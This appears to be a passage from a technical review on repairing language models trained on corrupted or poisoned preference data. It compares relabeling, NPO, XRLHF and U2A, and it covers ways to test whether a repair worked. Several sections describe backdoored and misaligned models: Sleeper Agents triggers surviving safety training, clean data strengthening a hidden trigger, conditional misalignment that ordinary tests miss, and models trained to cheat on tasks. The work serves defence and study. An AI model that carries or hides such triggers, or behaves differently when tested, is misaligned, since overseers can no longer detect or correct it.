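|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Same soft label for every pair | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Loss corrected for the error rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The corrected loss subtracts the average effect of random errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it when the error rate ε is known:

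L = [ (1 − ε) · L(recorded label) − ε · L(reversed label) ] / (1 − 2ε)

If 15% of the labels are wrong, the loss can be corrected by giving the recorded label a weight of 1.21 and the reversed label a weight of −0.21. Over many pairs, this averages out to the loss on correct labels. The method assumes that errors are random, so it doesn't correct for raters who consistently favor one kind of answer.

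PLC-DPO and RW-DPO adjust each pair separately during training. RW-DPO gives each label a weight from 0 to 1, where 1 means trust the label, 0 means reverse it, and 0.5 means ignore the pair. *PLC-DPO* reports that its full method had an average win rate of 59.0% in tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The rate was 57.6% without the option to treat a pair as a tie and 51.6% without the option to reverse a label.

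Reversing labels therefore seems essential to PLC-DPO, but perhaps not because it finds the errors. When Luo and colleagues swapped 20% of the labels, the swapped pairs received 20% of PLC-DPO's total correction, the share expected by chance, and 43% of RW-DPO's. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been swapped, so part of their benefit probably comes from keeping the model from becoming overconfident about any pair. They can make retraining safer, but they leave the errors in the data set, and a later model trained in the ordinary way would learn from them.

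### Who should provide the new labels?

New labels help only if they are more accurate than the old ones. If 3% of the labels are wrong and a judge errs 14% of the time, having it relabel everything would raise the error rate to 14%. If the same judge relabeled only a suspect group in which 90% of the labels were wrong, the error rate in that group would fall to 14%.

Liu and colleagues report that on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, GPT-4o was wrong in 40% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 35%, and o3-mini in 14% when set to reason at length. Those models are now old, and ordinary pairs are easier, so a current judge should do better. But judges can share the raters' weaknesses. INF-ORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, was right 92% of the time on the easiest part of a test of style bias and 54% on the hardest part, where the worse answer has the more attractive style.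 Such a judge would fail to correct many of the labels that raters got wrong because of style.

People also disagree often. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labelers. If every pair has a right answer and two raters err independently, each with accuracy a, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

If raters choose between two options, are equally accurate and make independent errors, agreement of 72.6% means that each is right about 84% of the time. A majority vote of three raters would be right 93% of the time, and a majority vote of five 97%. Adding more raters would not correct a bias they all share.

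Good instructions and tools can matter as much as extra raters. Liu and colleagues started with a reward model that scored 71.0 and improved its data in three ways. The score rose to 71.4 when people saw only the conversation and the two answers, and to 72.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer should contain. It reached 74.2 when they could also use search engines and AI assistants and had to check facts and run code. In a separate test, filtering by language models alone added only 0.1 points.

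Judges cost far less than human labelers. At the price Goodfire paid for its judge, screening all of UltraFeedback's training pairs would cost about $80. If a careful human label takes five minutes at $30 an hour, it costs $2.50. Three labels for each of 2,000 suspicious pairs would then cost $15,000, and three for every pair in the data set about $458,000. It therefore makes sense to have a judge flag suspicious pairs and have people decide which labels to change.

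### Labels that record a disagreement

All of this assumes that each pair has a right label. A label that looks wrong may instead come from a rater with different priorities. In 2026, *Helpful or Safe?* tested this by rescoring the answers in 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with three reward models. Two general-purpose models matched the recorded label in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. The third, trained to judge safety, matched it in only 45.2%, slightly below chance.

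The study concludes that the labels favor helpfulness when it conflicts with safety. The evidence for this is modest, since the labels match the safety scorer on 45.2% of pairs, just 24 pairs short of half, and many prompts probably raise no safety question. Still, the result shows the danger of treating every disagreement as an error. A developer who reversed every label that conflicts with the safety scorer would change 274 of the 500, which amounts to giving the model different values.

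Argilla's new labels also involved a choice of values, because averaging the four ratings gives helpfulness and honesty equal weight and leaves out safety. The scoring error affected only about 3% of the pairs, so most of the 30,000 changes must have come from using a different measure of quality.

One way to tell an error from a disagreement is to ask the same rater again, with the same instructions. A careless rater will often change the answer, while one with different priorities will probably repeat it. This was unnecessary for the UltraFeedback error because GPT-4's critique already contradicted the score.

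If raters genuinely disagree about a pair, the developer can collect several votes and use their split as a soft label. When seven of ten raters prefer an answer, the target is 70%, and no rater's vote is treated as an error. PLC-DPO's tie option can't replace those votes, because it barely separates disputed pairs from unanimous ones. On MultiPref, a data set with several human judgments per pair, the option's average weight was only slightly higher when raters were divided (0.090) than when they were unanimous (0.081), a difference too small to identify disputed pairs.

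Deleting disputed pairs is simpler than correcting their labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests dropping pairs on which fewer than 70% of raters agree. This works for close calls between similar answers. But if most of the disputed pairs involve one conflict, such as how much to help with a risky request, deleting them removes much of the model's guidance on that question. A soft label, which records how the raters split, can also fail here. If raters are firmly divided 60–40, it trains the model toward a mild preference that none of them holds.

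For conflicts of this kind, it is better to keep a separate label for each quality and decide openly how much each should count. UltraFeedback's original ratings make this possible for helpfulness and honesty, but the pairs built from them show only which response was preferred overall. Developers should save the original ratings in case they need to rebuild the pairs.

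## Can further training cancel the corrupted feedback?

Negative fine-tuning avoids the retraining that deletion and relabeling require. It needs no earlier checkpoint and usually much less computing time, but it can damage answers that were fine. The amount of damage depends heavily on the loss function and on what limits changes to the rest of the model.

### Two ways to push against a pair

Suppose a policy was trained with DPO on a pair with the wrong label. Its margin m on that pair is the implicit reward of the answer wrongly recorded as chosen, minus the implicit reward of the other answer. A positive margin means DPO moved the policy toward the wrong answer, and a margin of 0 means the policy has the same relative preference as before DPO. The original training minimized −log σ(m), which raised m, so a repair has to lower it.

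Gradient ascent reverses the original training by lowering log σ(m). The slope of log σ(m) is σ(−m), so each step lowers m by the step size times σ(−m). This factor approaches 1 as m falls, so the updates never shrink to zero. Training on the pair with its labels swapped instead uses the loss −log σ(−m), whose slope is σ(m), so the updates shrink toward zero as m falls.

The next table follows one pair that starts with a margin of 2. The step size is 0.01, and training can change only the margin.

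| Steps | Margin under gradient ascent | Margin when training on the swapped pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 300 | 1.6 | −0.1 |
| 1,125 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 2,000 | −10.6 | −2.7 |
| 10,000 | −90.6 | −4.5 |

Gradient ascent starts slowly because σ(−2) is only 0.12, but it soon lowers the margin by almost 0.01 at every step and never slows down. With β at 0.1, a margin of −90.6 means that the odds of the wrong answer against the other one have fallen by a factor of e⁹⁰⁶ from their level before DPO, which is more than any repair needs.

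Training on the swapped pair amounts to relabeling without the restart. It is safer than gradient ascent, but it treats the originally rejected answer as good. If both answers flatter the user, swapping the labels trains the policy to flatter in a different way.

### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) needs only the bad answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Negative Preference Optimization* after seeing gradient ascent damage language models. They used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns invented biographies of 200 fictitious authors and then has to forget some of them. Under gradient ascent, the model's ability on other tasks quickly dropped to zero. Its forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, and its answers turned into gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse and attribute it to gradient ascent pushing equally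 hard even when the model would never write the unwanted answer.

NPO takes the DPO loss and leaves out the chosen answer:

L = −(2/β) log σ( −β log[π(y|x)/π_f(y|x)] )

Here y is the bad answer and π_f is the faulty model as it stood when the repair began. If ρ is the ratio π(y|x)/π_f(y|x), the push on the answer's log-probability has the weight

w = 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β)

At the start ρ is 1, so w is 1 and NPO's update is as strong as gradient ascent's. The weight then shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, and β controls how soon this happens. With β at 1, the weight halves once the answer is a third as likely as it was at the start. With β at 0.1, the weight halves only once the answer is about 59,000 times less likely. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

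Zhang and colleagues proved that a model drifts exponentially more slowly under NPO. The drift grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, much like the right-hand column of the table. On TOFU, NPO-based methods were the first to give reasonable results when the model had to forget half of the data or more, while earlier methods struggled to forget even a tenth.

A fading push limits the damage but does nothing to protect particular abilities. Most methods therefore add a penalty:

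total loss = push against the bad examples + λ · penalty

The penalty can be the ordinary training loss on good examples, the KL divergence from the faulty model on other prompts, or the squared distance from the faulty model's parameters. A KL penalty keeps the repaired model's answers close to the faulty model's, so if the faulty model also flatters users on the penalty prompts, the penalty will help preserve the flattery. A developer should therefore choose prompts on which the faulty model's answers are known to be good.

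### Working through the reward model

Training directly against the corrupted preference pairs works for DPO but not for RLHF, because an RLHF policy learned only from the reward model's scores. XRLHF, the method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, therefore repairs the reward model and then the policy.

XRLHF starts from a bad answer and looks for the pairs that gave it a high reward. The last layer of the reward model turns a prompt and answer into a list of features, φ(x, y), and the reward is a weighted sum of these features. Each training pair has a difference vector:

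dᵢ = φ(xᵢ, y⁺) − φ(xᵢ, y⁻)

Training the reward model gives these differences high rewards, so an answer whose features resemble them will tend to score well too. XRLHF searches for a small set of pairs whose differences combine to match the bad answer:

φ(x, y) = ω₁d₁ + ω₂d₂ + …

The weights ωᵢ are never negative and add to 1, so the bad answer's reward is a weighted average of the reward gaps in those pairs. For example, if two pairs have gaps of 3 and 1 and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the bad answer gets a reward of 2.4. The algorithm adds pairs one at a time, starting with the nearest to the bad answer, until some combination of them can match it. If no combination can match it exactly, the algorithm uses the closest point that a combination can reach.

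In one case, a user wanted to look professional for a job interview at a coffee shop, and the model suggested leggings and a cropped sweater. XRLHF traced this partly to a preference pair about comfortable casual pants, in which the chosen answer recommended leggings. That label was reasonable for its prompt, so deleting the pair and retraining could have made the model worse at advice on casual clothes. The paper gives this as one argument for a more limited repair.

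XRLHF next applies gradient ascent to the selected pairs, which produces a new reward model r_u. This may damage the scores of unrelated answers, so the policy trains on r_u only for the prompts that had bad answers. The policy maximizes

average of r_u(x, y) on the affected prompts − β · average of KL(π ‖ π_f) on the other prompts

The second term holds the policy near its old behavior wherever that behavior was satisfactory.

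The researchers tested XRLHF on models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, using Anthropic's dialogue data and the TL;DR summaries. They set aside 500 prompts for each task and had a ready-made reward model score the policy's answers. People rated 50 of the answers to choose a cutoff score, and 24–29% of the 500 fell below it. The next table shows how often each policy beat the SFT model on new test prompts, before and after the repair.

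| Model and task | Judged by the ready-made reward model | Judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B, dialogue | 68.3% → 76.4% | 68.0% → 78.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, dialogue | 69.8% → 75.8% | 67.5% → 76.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 65.8% → 76.8% | 70.4% → 79.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, summaries | 63.6% → 75.2% | 68.4% → 72.5% |

These policies were trained with PPO. With ReMax, another reinforcement learning algorithm, the gains were 7 to 13 percentage points. GPT-4's judgments are better evidence than the ready-made reward model's scores, because that reward model was also used to select the bad answers to repair.

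The improvement may not come entirely from undoing bad pairs. Unlike the original training, XRLHF used new judgments on 500 prompts. A second round of ordinary reinforcement learning with the same judgments might have helped too, and the comparison does not rule this out. The experiment also used public data that already contained some misleading pairs, with no corruption added deliberately, so the results show better answers overall but not the removal of a known fault.

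The KL penalty was essential. Without it, the repaired policies beat the originals on 83–92% of the affected prompts, compared with 69–81% with it. But across all 500 prompts, the policies repaired without the penalty won only 32–51% of the time, so most of these policies were worse overall than before the repair. For OPT 1.3B with PPO, these figures imply that on prompts whose original answers were satisfactory, the repaired policy won about 72% of comparisons when trained with the penalty and 25% when trained without it.

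The paper's claim that XRLHF needs fewer resources is based on how little data it uses. XRLHF selected about 840 to 1,070 pairs for each model, or 2.2–2.4% of the reward model's training data, and the policy stage used about 3% as many examples as the original reinforcement learning. The researchers did not retrain a model without the selected pairs, so it is unknown which repair would have given better answers. These figures also leave out the computation needed to find the pairs. In the worst case, the search's running time grows with the 4.5th power of the number of pairs, so doubling the data could make the search take about 23 times as long.

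### Tests against planted data

Evidence from planted corruption is less encouraging. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods, including gradient ascent, Scrub and SSD. They gave each method the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing time of the original training. The models were ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, trained to judge whether movie reviews were positive. There were four kinds of attack:

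- Indiscriminate: altered images that lower the classifier's accuracy on everything.
- Targeted: altered images that make the classifier misread a few chosen pictures.
- Backdoor: reviews with a trigger word that makes GPT-2 give the attacker's verdict.
- Gaussian: faint random noise that hardly affects behavior but leaves a measurable trace in the model's gradients.

No method removed all four. The next table gives the study's exact accuracy figures for the indiscriminate attack on the image classifier when the methods had the full 10% of computing time.

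| Repair | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% |
| Gradient ascent mixed with training on clean data | 10% | 10% |
| Retraining only the last layers | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Scrub | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Further training on clean data | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| Full retraining | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Gradient ascent reduced the classifier's accuracy to 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. But continuing to train on the clean images, the simplest method, closed 80% of the gap to full retraining with 750 poisoned images and 87% with 1,250. The paper's title is therefore too strong for this attack.

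However, further training on clean data typically failed against the targeted and Gaussian attacks. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples move the model further than ordinary examples do, and in a direction almost at right angles to the directions in which clean examples move it, so clean training does little to undo their effect. Their experiments with simple linear models support this. If this also holds for language models, a repair has to use the poisoned examples themselves, which is an argument for negative fine-tuning despite the collapse of gradient ascent.

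Results did not carry over well from images to text. Gradient ascent reduced the targeted and Gaussian poisons in the image classifier but did not achieve similar reductions in GPT-2. Adding random noise to further clean training worked against the Gaussian poison in GPT-2 but not against the backdoor, and this method could lower GPT-2's accuracy by 10%.

This study gives reason for caution about gradient ascent, but it is weaker evidence about repairing today's chatbots, because GPT-2 dates from 2019, none of the tests used preference data, and NPO was not among the eight methods. The Gaussian test also applies the matching standard, since it checks for traces of the poisoned data even when the model behaves normally.

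Later studies report more mixed results. *DUP* (2025) reports that its method removes backdoors from several kinds of language model while keeping their ordinary performance. The method looks for examples with unusual internal activations, then trains small LoRA adapters to remove what the model learned from them. In *MUBox* (2025), which tested ResNet-18, success varied widely with the type of attack. One method kept the classifier's accuracy when undoing 2,500 false labels but not when undoing 5,000.

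A developer who knows the trigger can also train the model to ignore it. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) does this by inserting the trigger into ordinary text and keeping the normal continuation. This gives the model a definite behavior to learn, so the training updates shrink once it has learned it. The study also trains a control model on the same kind of text without triggers, because further training alone can weaken a backdoor. Other tests of negative fine-tuning would benefit from the same control.

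The main experiments in Fu and colleagues' benchmark of poisoned preference data measure how well attacks work, but one result is relevant to repair. They poisoned pairs whose prompts gave the current year as 2024 or 2025 and left pairs marked 2022 or 2023 clean. After training on this data, Llama 3 8B scored about 63 for helpfulness on the clean years and 27 on the poisoned ones. It scored 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, though neither year appeared in training. A backdoor can therefore respond to triggers that don't appear in any pair on the developer's list of corrupted data, so the repair data should include variations on the known trigger.

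### Forgetting an error and recovering the right answer

A model can stop giving a bad answer without going back to the good one. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) measured these two outcomes separately in *RESTOR*. Llama 3 8B initially answered 65.8% of 1,051 questions about 50 famous people correctly. They then trained it on 3,000 passages containing false claims about those people, such as a wrong birthplace for Nelson Mandela. Each false claim appeared about 60 times.

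The false facts did more harm when the passages also contained true facts about unrelated subjects. Accuracy fell to 61.5% without the unrelated facts and to 44.5% with the most of them. Rezaei and colleagues then gave each repair method the bad passages but no correct information about the 50 people. NPO restored accuracy to between 62.8% and 64.9% in every version of the test, close to the original level. Gradient ascent lowered it further every time, to between 32.7% and 49.3%.

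The difference is clearest for individual facts. The next table covers one of the heavily padded versions. Its first three columns show what happened to facts that the original model knew and the corrupted model got wrong. The last column shows how many of the facts that survived the corruption were lost in the repair. The KL method trains the model to differ as much as possible from its corrupted predictions on the bad passages.

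| Method | Right answer recovered | New wrong answer | Error unchanged | Surviving facts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 21% | 66% | 12% | 32% |
| KL method | 39% | 50% | 11% | 26% |
| NPO | 73% | 20% | 6% | 4% |

Gradient ascent made the false answer less likely, but much of the lost probability went to other plausible wrong answers. Similarly, a chatbot that learns not to flatter might become evasive or needlessly critical instead of honest. This risk is smaller for a reward model that compares two answers, since lowering one answer's score raises the other's relative to it.

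NPO succeeded without training on any correct facts, so the original knowledge must still have been in the model. The method worked best on the kinds of facts the model had already been reliable on, such as people's citizenship and languages, and often failed on causes of death and awards. This suggests that negative fine-tuning is most likely to repair preferences when the policy behaved well before the corrupted training. If the SFT model was already sycophantic, as OLMo 3's was when users named a specific wrong answer, there may be no good behavior to recover.

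Removing the true but unrelated facts from the repair data also helped the weaker methods. In the version shown in the table, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 47.5% after gradient ascent and from 42.0% to 57.7% after the KL method. Accuracy after NPO fell slightly, from 63.4% to 60.5%. By analogy, a developer using gradient ascent might do better by applying it only to the flattering sentence rather than the whole answer.

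Every method failed when the corruption had no clear pattern. Rezaei and colleagues took Wikipedia passages and replaced common names with the names of five of the famous people, so that a sentence about someone named John became one about Mandela. Accuracy on these five people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and was between 28.4% and 32.4% after the repairs.

Even the successful repairs had favorable conditions. The corruption and the repair both changed the same small set of LoRA parameters, so the repair could in principle restore the original model exactly. Corruption that affects all of a model's parameters may be harder to undo. The experiments also dealt with facts, and repair may work differently on preferences, such as a preference for flattery.

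### A comparison with retraining on preference data

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, come closest to comparing negative fine-tuning with retraining on preference data. They also tested whether it helps to push against every bad answer. Let J be the average reward of the model's answers, ℓ the log-probability of one bad answer, and ω the strength of the push. The repair minimizes

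ω · ℓ(θ) + ‖θ − θ_f‖²

where θ_f stands for the faulty model's parameters. For a small push, the parameters move by −(ω/2)∇ℓ, so the average reward changes by about

−(ω/2) ∇J · ∇ℓ

Training against a bad answer improves the model only if the parameter change that makes that answer less likely also raises rewards elsewhere. A gradient similarity score, like those used for data attribution, measures whether it does. Feng and colleagues tested this with 150 random groups of 32 bad answers each, and training against some of the groups made the model worse.

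The method, U2A, uses this score to choose which bad answers to train against and how strongly. It can be combined with gradient ascent or NPO. The next table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on SafeRLHF, a data set about harmful requests. A less negative reward is better. The attack column gives one of the paper's four measures of how often harmful requests succeeded. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text, so an increase is a sign of damage.

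| Repair | Reward | Successful attacks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −19.8 | 85% | 7.6 |
| Full retraining without the bad answers | −17.9 | 74% | 10.4 |
| Gradient ascent on all bad answers | −18.0 | 83% | 20.4 |
| NPO on all bad answers | −18.0 | 86% | 11.2 |
| Gradient ascent with U2A | −7.6 | 16% | 17.9 |
| NPO with U2A | −13.8 | 70% | 20.2 |

Training against all the bad answers was no better than retraining, and gradient ascent nearly tripled the perplexity. With U2A, gradient ascent reduced successful attacks far more than retraining did. Negative fine-tuning fails the standard of matching a retrained model, but it can produce better behavior because it teaches the model to avoid the bad answers, whereas a retrained model never learned from them.

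The reward column is a favorable measure for U2A because U2A chooses examples for their expected effect on reward. Win rates on UltraFeedback are a better check. Adjusted for answer length, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate was 10.6% without repair, 15.5% after retraining and 24.8% after gradient ascent with U2A. Ordinary DPO, which also had good answers to learn from, reached 25.3%. For Qwen2.5 14B, the corresponding rates were 8.0% without repair, 9.5% after retraining, 15.0% after gradient ascent with U2A and 14.5% after DPO.

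NPO lacked the clear advantage here that it had in the tests by Rezaei and colleagues. On Llama 2 7B, it hardly changed the rate of successful attacks, with or without U2A, while gradient ascent with U2A cut the rate from 84% to 11%. This is possibly because the tasks differ. NPO's gentler updates may be enough to recover a fact still stored in the model, but too weak to change an ingrained behavior. A developer would have to try both methods and compare the side effects.

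Feng and colleagues also found that training against a few bad answers produced most of the improvement. Beyond a certain number, training against more of them brought no further gain or a slight loss, but adding good answers improved the results. A developer who can write or collect good replacements should therefore use them rather than rely on bad answers alone.

These experiments do not establish how well negative fine-tuning repairs corrupted labels, because the bad answers were examples the model had learned to imitate, not preference pairs with the wrong answer marked as chosen.

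### What the saving is worth

How much computing time a repair saves depends on which training stages the developer would otherwise have to repeat. At the prices given earlier, repeating DPO and reinforcement learning costs about $13,000 for Olmo 3 Instruct and $193,000 for Olmo 3 Think. A repair that used 10% of that computing time would save about $12,000 for Instruct and $174,000 for Think. If DPO is the last stage, the developer would repeat only that stage, at about $1,550 for a run like Instruct's. The same repair would then save only about $1,400, which is a poor reason to risk a drop in general ability.

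Negative fine-tuning is more attractive when retraining without the corrupted data is expensive or impossible, for example because the developer has lost the early checkpoint or the corruption goes back to pretraining. It may also suit cases where the developer has found only some of the bad examples, because full retraining would train the model on the rest again. Schoepf and colleagues demonstrated this problem in image classifiers.

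Side effects matter more if the developer repairs the same model several times. No published experiment seems to have tested repeated repairs for corrupted feedback, but the RESTOR figures allow a rough estimate. One repair with NPO lost about 4% of the surviving facts, and one with gradient ascent lost 32%. If each repair lost the same share of the remaining facts, five repairs would leave 83% with NPO and 14% with gradient ascent. Real losses could be smaller, because later repairs might damage the same vulnerable facts again, or larger, because the collapse that Zhang and colleagues describe gets worse the longer gradient ascent continues.

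A drift penalty may not prevent this accumulation. If the penalty measures drift from the previous repaired version, each repair can move the model a little further, with no limit on the total. Measuring drift from the first deployed version does limit the total, but that version has the faults that earlier repairs removed, so the penalty could bring some of them back.

A safer procedure is to keep one growing list of bad examples and, for each new repair, return to the first deployed version and train it against the whole list at once. The model then goes through only one repair, however many faults the developer has found. But a longer list requires more of this training, and both the 5,000 false labels in *MUBox* and the weaker examples in the U2A tests suggest that such training has a limit.

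## How can a developer tell whether a repair worked?

Good results on the prompts where people noticed the fault are weak evidence that a repair worked, because those results would probably improve even if the model had not changed. Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 5% of its answers, whatever the prompt, and the developer samples one answer to each of 1,000 prompts. About 50 answers will be flattering. If the developer reruns those 50 prompts on the same model, only two or three will produce flattery, an apparent improvement of 95%. This happens because the developer selected prompts that had failed by chance.

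The developer may also have used those prompts as training examples in the repair. The model could then have learned to answer them well without changing how it answers other prompts.

### New prompts and distant ones

New prompts of the same kind, like those Goodfire set aside for testing its retrained models, avoid both problems. How many answers a test needs depends on how small a residual effect the developer wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two models whose fault rates are near p, each model has to give about

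n = 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

independent answers. About 70 answers per model are enough to tell OLMo 3 7B's 12% rate of giving in to users after SFT from its 32% after DPO, but telling 12% from 14% takes about 4,500. Repeated answers to one prompt are not independent, so it is better to add prompts than to sample the same ones more often.

The test also needs prompts far from the original fault, because a repair can confine a fault to contexts that resemble the bad data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed this for emergent misalignment, the kind of fault that Rosser and Lee planted. They trained GPT-4o on bad examples mixed with or followed by good ones, then asked it open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, each in an ordinary form and in a form that shared some feature with the bad data.

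| Training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary form | Misaligned answers, form resembling the bad data |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | About 0.1% or less | 0.41% |

In the first experiment, the shared feature was the sea. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In the other two experiments, the shared feature was an instruction in the system prompt to format the answer as a Python string.

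The last row is the closest to a repair by further training, and its residual effect is small, roughly ten answers in 2,400. The second row is more like retraining after the developer has removed only some of the bad examples from the data. That model would have passed an ordinary safety test, even though it misbehaved in more than a fifth of its answers under the coding prompt.

A developer can build tests of a repair from the corrupted pairs by asking about unrelated matters while reusing the pairs' subject, format or system prompt. The tests still have to measure the right behavior. OpenAI's launch tests for the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, did not measure sycophancy.

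### Known and guessed triggers

If the corrupted data contained a trigger, the developer should test the exact trigger and many variations on it, because unexpected variations can also work. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to tie the bad behavior to the prompt so that the model behaves well when the prompt is absent. The trained models almost never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt. They nearly always did with the training prompt, and often did with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

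The results also varied between training runs that differed only in their random seeds. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. A clean result for one retrained model therefore does not guarantee a clean result from another run on the same data.

A developer who does not know the trigger can look for phrases that are common in the flagged pairs and rare elsewhere. But this search can miss a trigger that nobody thought of, and further training may not remove the model's response to it. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. This backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which the researchers looked for prompts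 that provoked the bad behavior and trained the model against it. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

Later results are more mixed. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, clean DPO disabled a backdoor planted during SFT, but one planted during DPO survived PPO. Dubiński and colleagues add that a trigger can arise without anyone planning it, since any feature that separates the bad examples from the good ones can become a trigger.

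### When clean data strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean examples to dilute any remaining poison can make a backdoor stronger. In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to answer only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, and the copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

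The same pattern appeared in three other settings. In one, the poisoned examples were obsolete bird names, which can lead a model to write like someone from the 19th century. In another, the examples showed the assistant cheating on tasks under a system prompt that invited cheating. The third used a small image classifier that learned to misread digits marked with a white patch. The table shows how often the unwanted behavior appeared when the trigger was present.

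| Poisoned examples | Alone | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists (Qwen3-8B) | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete bird names (Qwen3-8B) | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Cheating on tasks (Qwen3-8B) | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabeled digits (image classifier) | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The number and bird experiments gave similar results on Gemma 3 4B, a model half the size. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so extra training time does not explain the main result.

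The cheating experiment is the closest to an incomplete repair, because every training set had 970 examples. Replacing 80% of the cheating examples with the model's own ordinary answers left 194, yet the rate of misaligned answers under the trigger prompt more than doubled. Without the trigger prompt, the rate stayed close to the untrained model's, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the change.

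Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. It takes a smaller change to link German to the task, and the link then has no effect in ordinary chat. Clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. They model the share of the trait that reaches a triggered chat as

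L = 1 / [ 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) ]

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give an L of 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean ones. With all that clean data in place, the developer would have to delete 99% of the poison to bring L back to 0.03.

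The formula is only a sketch and does not explain why a very large number of poisoned examples worked in Gemma without clean data. The experiments also used small models and supervised fine-tuning, mostly with LoRA, so nobody knows how strong the effect is for preference pairs. But preference data often meets the conditions for the effect, since a few pairs with a trigger are usually mixed with thousands of similar pairs without one.

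A developer should test a model trained on the whole mixture, because a suspicious batch can look harmless when tested alone. Adding clean examples that contain the trigger should be safer than adding clean examples without it, because they train the model not to respond to the trigger with the bad behavior. If the trigger is a mark of the data's source, such as a template or a name, removing it from every example may also help. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

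### General ability

A repair can lower the fault rate by breaking the model. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen it. They measured the fault as the share of questions that a model answered correctly without the hint but answered with the suggested wrong choice when given the hint. They then compared several repairs, including PEARL, their own form of reinforcement learning, which starts some training answers partway through a stored faulty answer so that the model learns to recover. The next table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

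| Model | Fault rate | Accuracy with hint | Accuracy without hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.8% | 42.9% | 53.8% |
| Faulty | 71.9% | 9.7% | 46.8% |
| Repaired by gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.7% | 39.5% |
| Repaired by SFT on correct answers | 3.9% | 45.6% | 47.4% |
| Repaired by PEARL | 1.6% | 48.1% | 49.7% |

Gradient ascent had the lowest fault rate, but the repaired model got almost every question wrong when the prompt included a hint. A chatbot repaired for flattery could fail in the same way by contradicting every user, so the test set should include users who are right.

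### Comparison with a clean model

A fault rate depends on who does the scoring, so it means little without a reference point. He and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, on insecure code until 29.5% of its answers to open questions were misaligned. They repaired it with general safety data and had several other language models judge the results. The table includes what appears to be the original model, before any training on insecure code.

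| Judge | Original | Repaired by SFT | Repaired by PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 1.4% | 8.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.1% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 13.0% | 12.1% | 0.1% |

With Nemotron as the judge, SFT appeared to return the model to normal, but with Qwen3-235B as the judge, the repaired model still gave about six times as many misaligned answers as the original. A developer who used only one judge and had no original model for comparison could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

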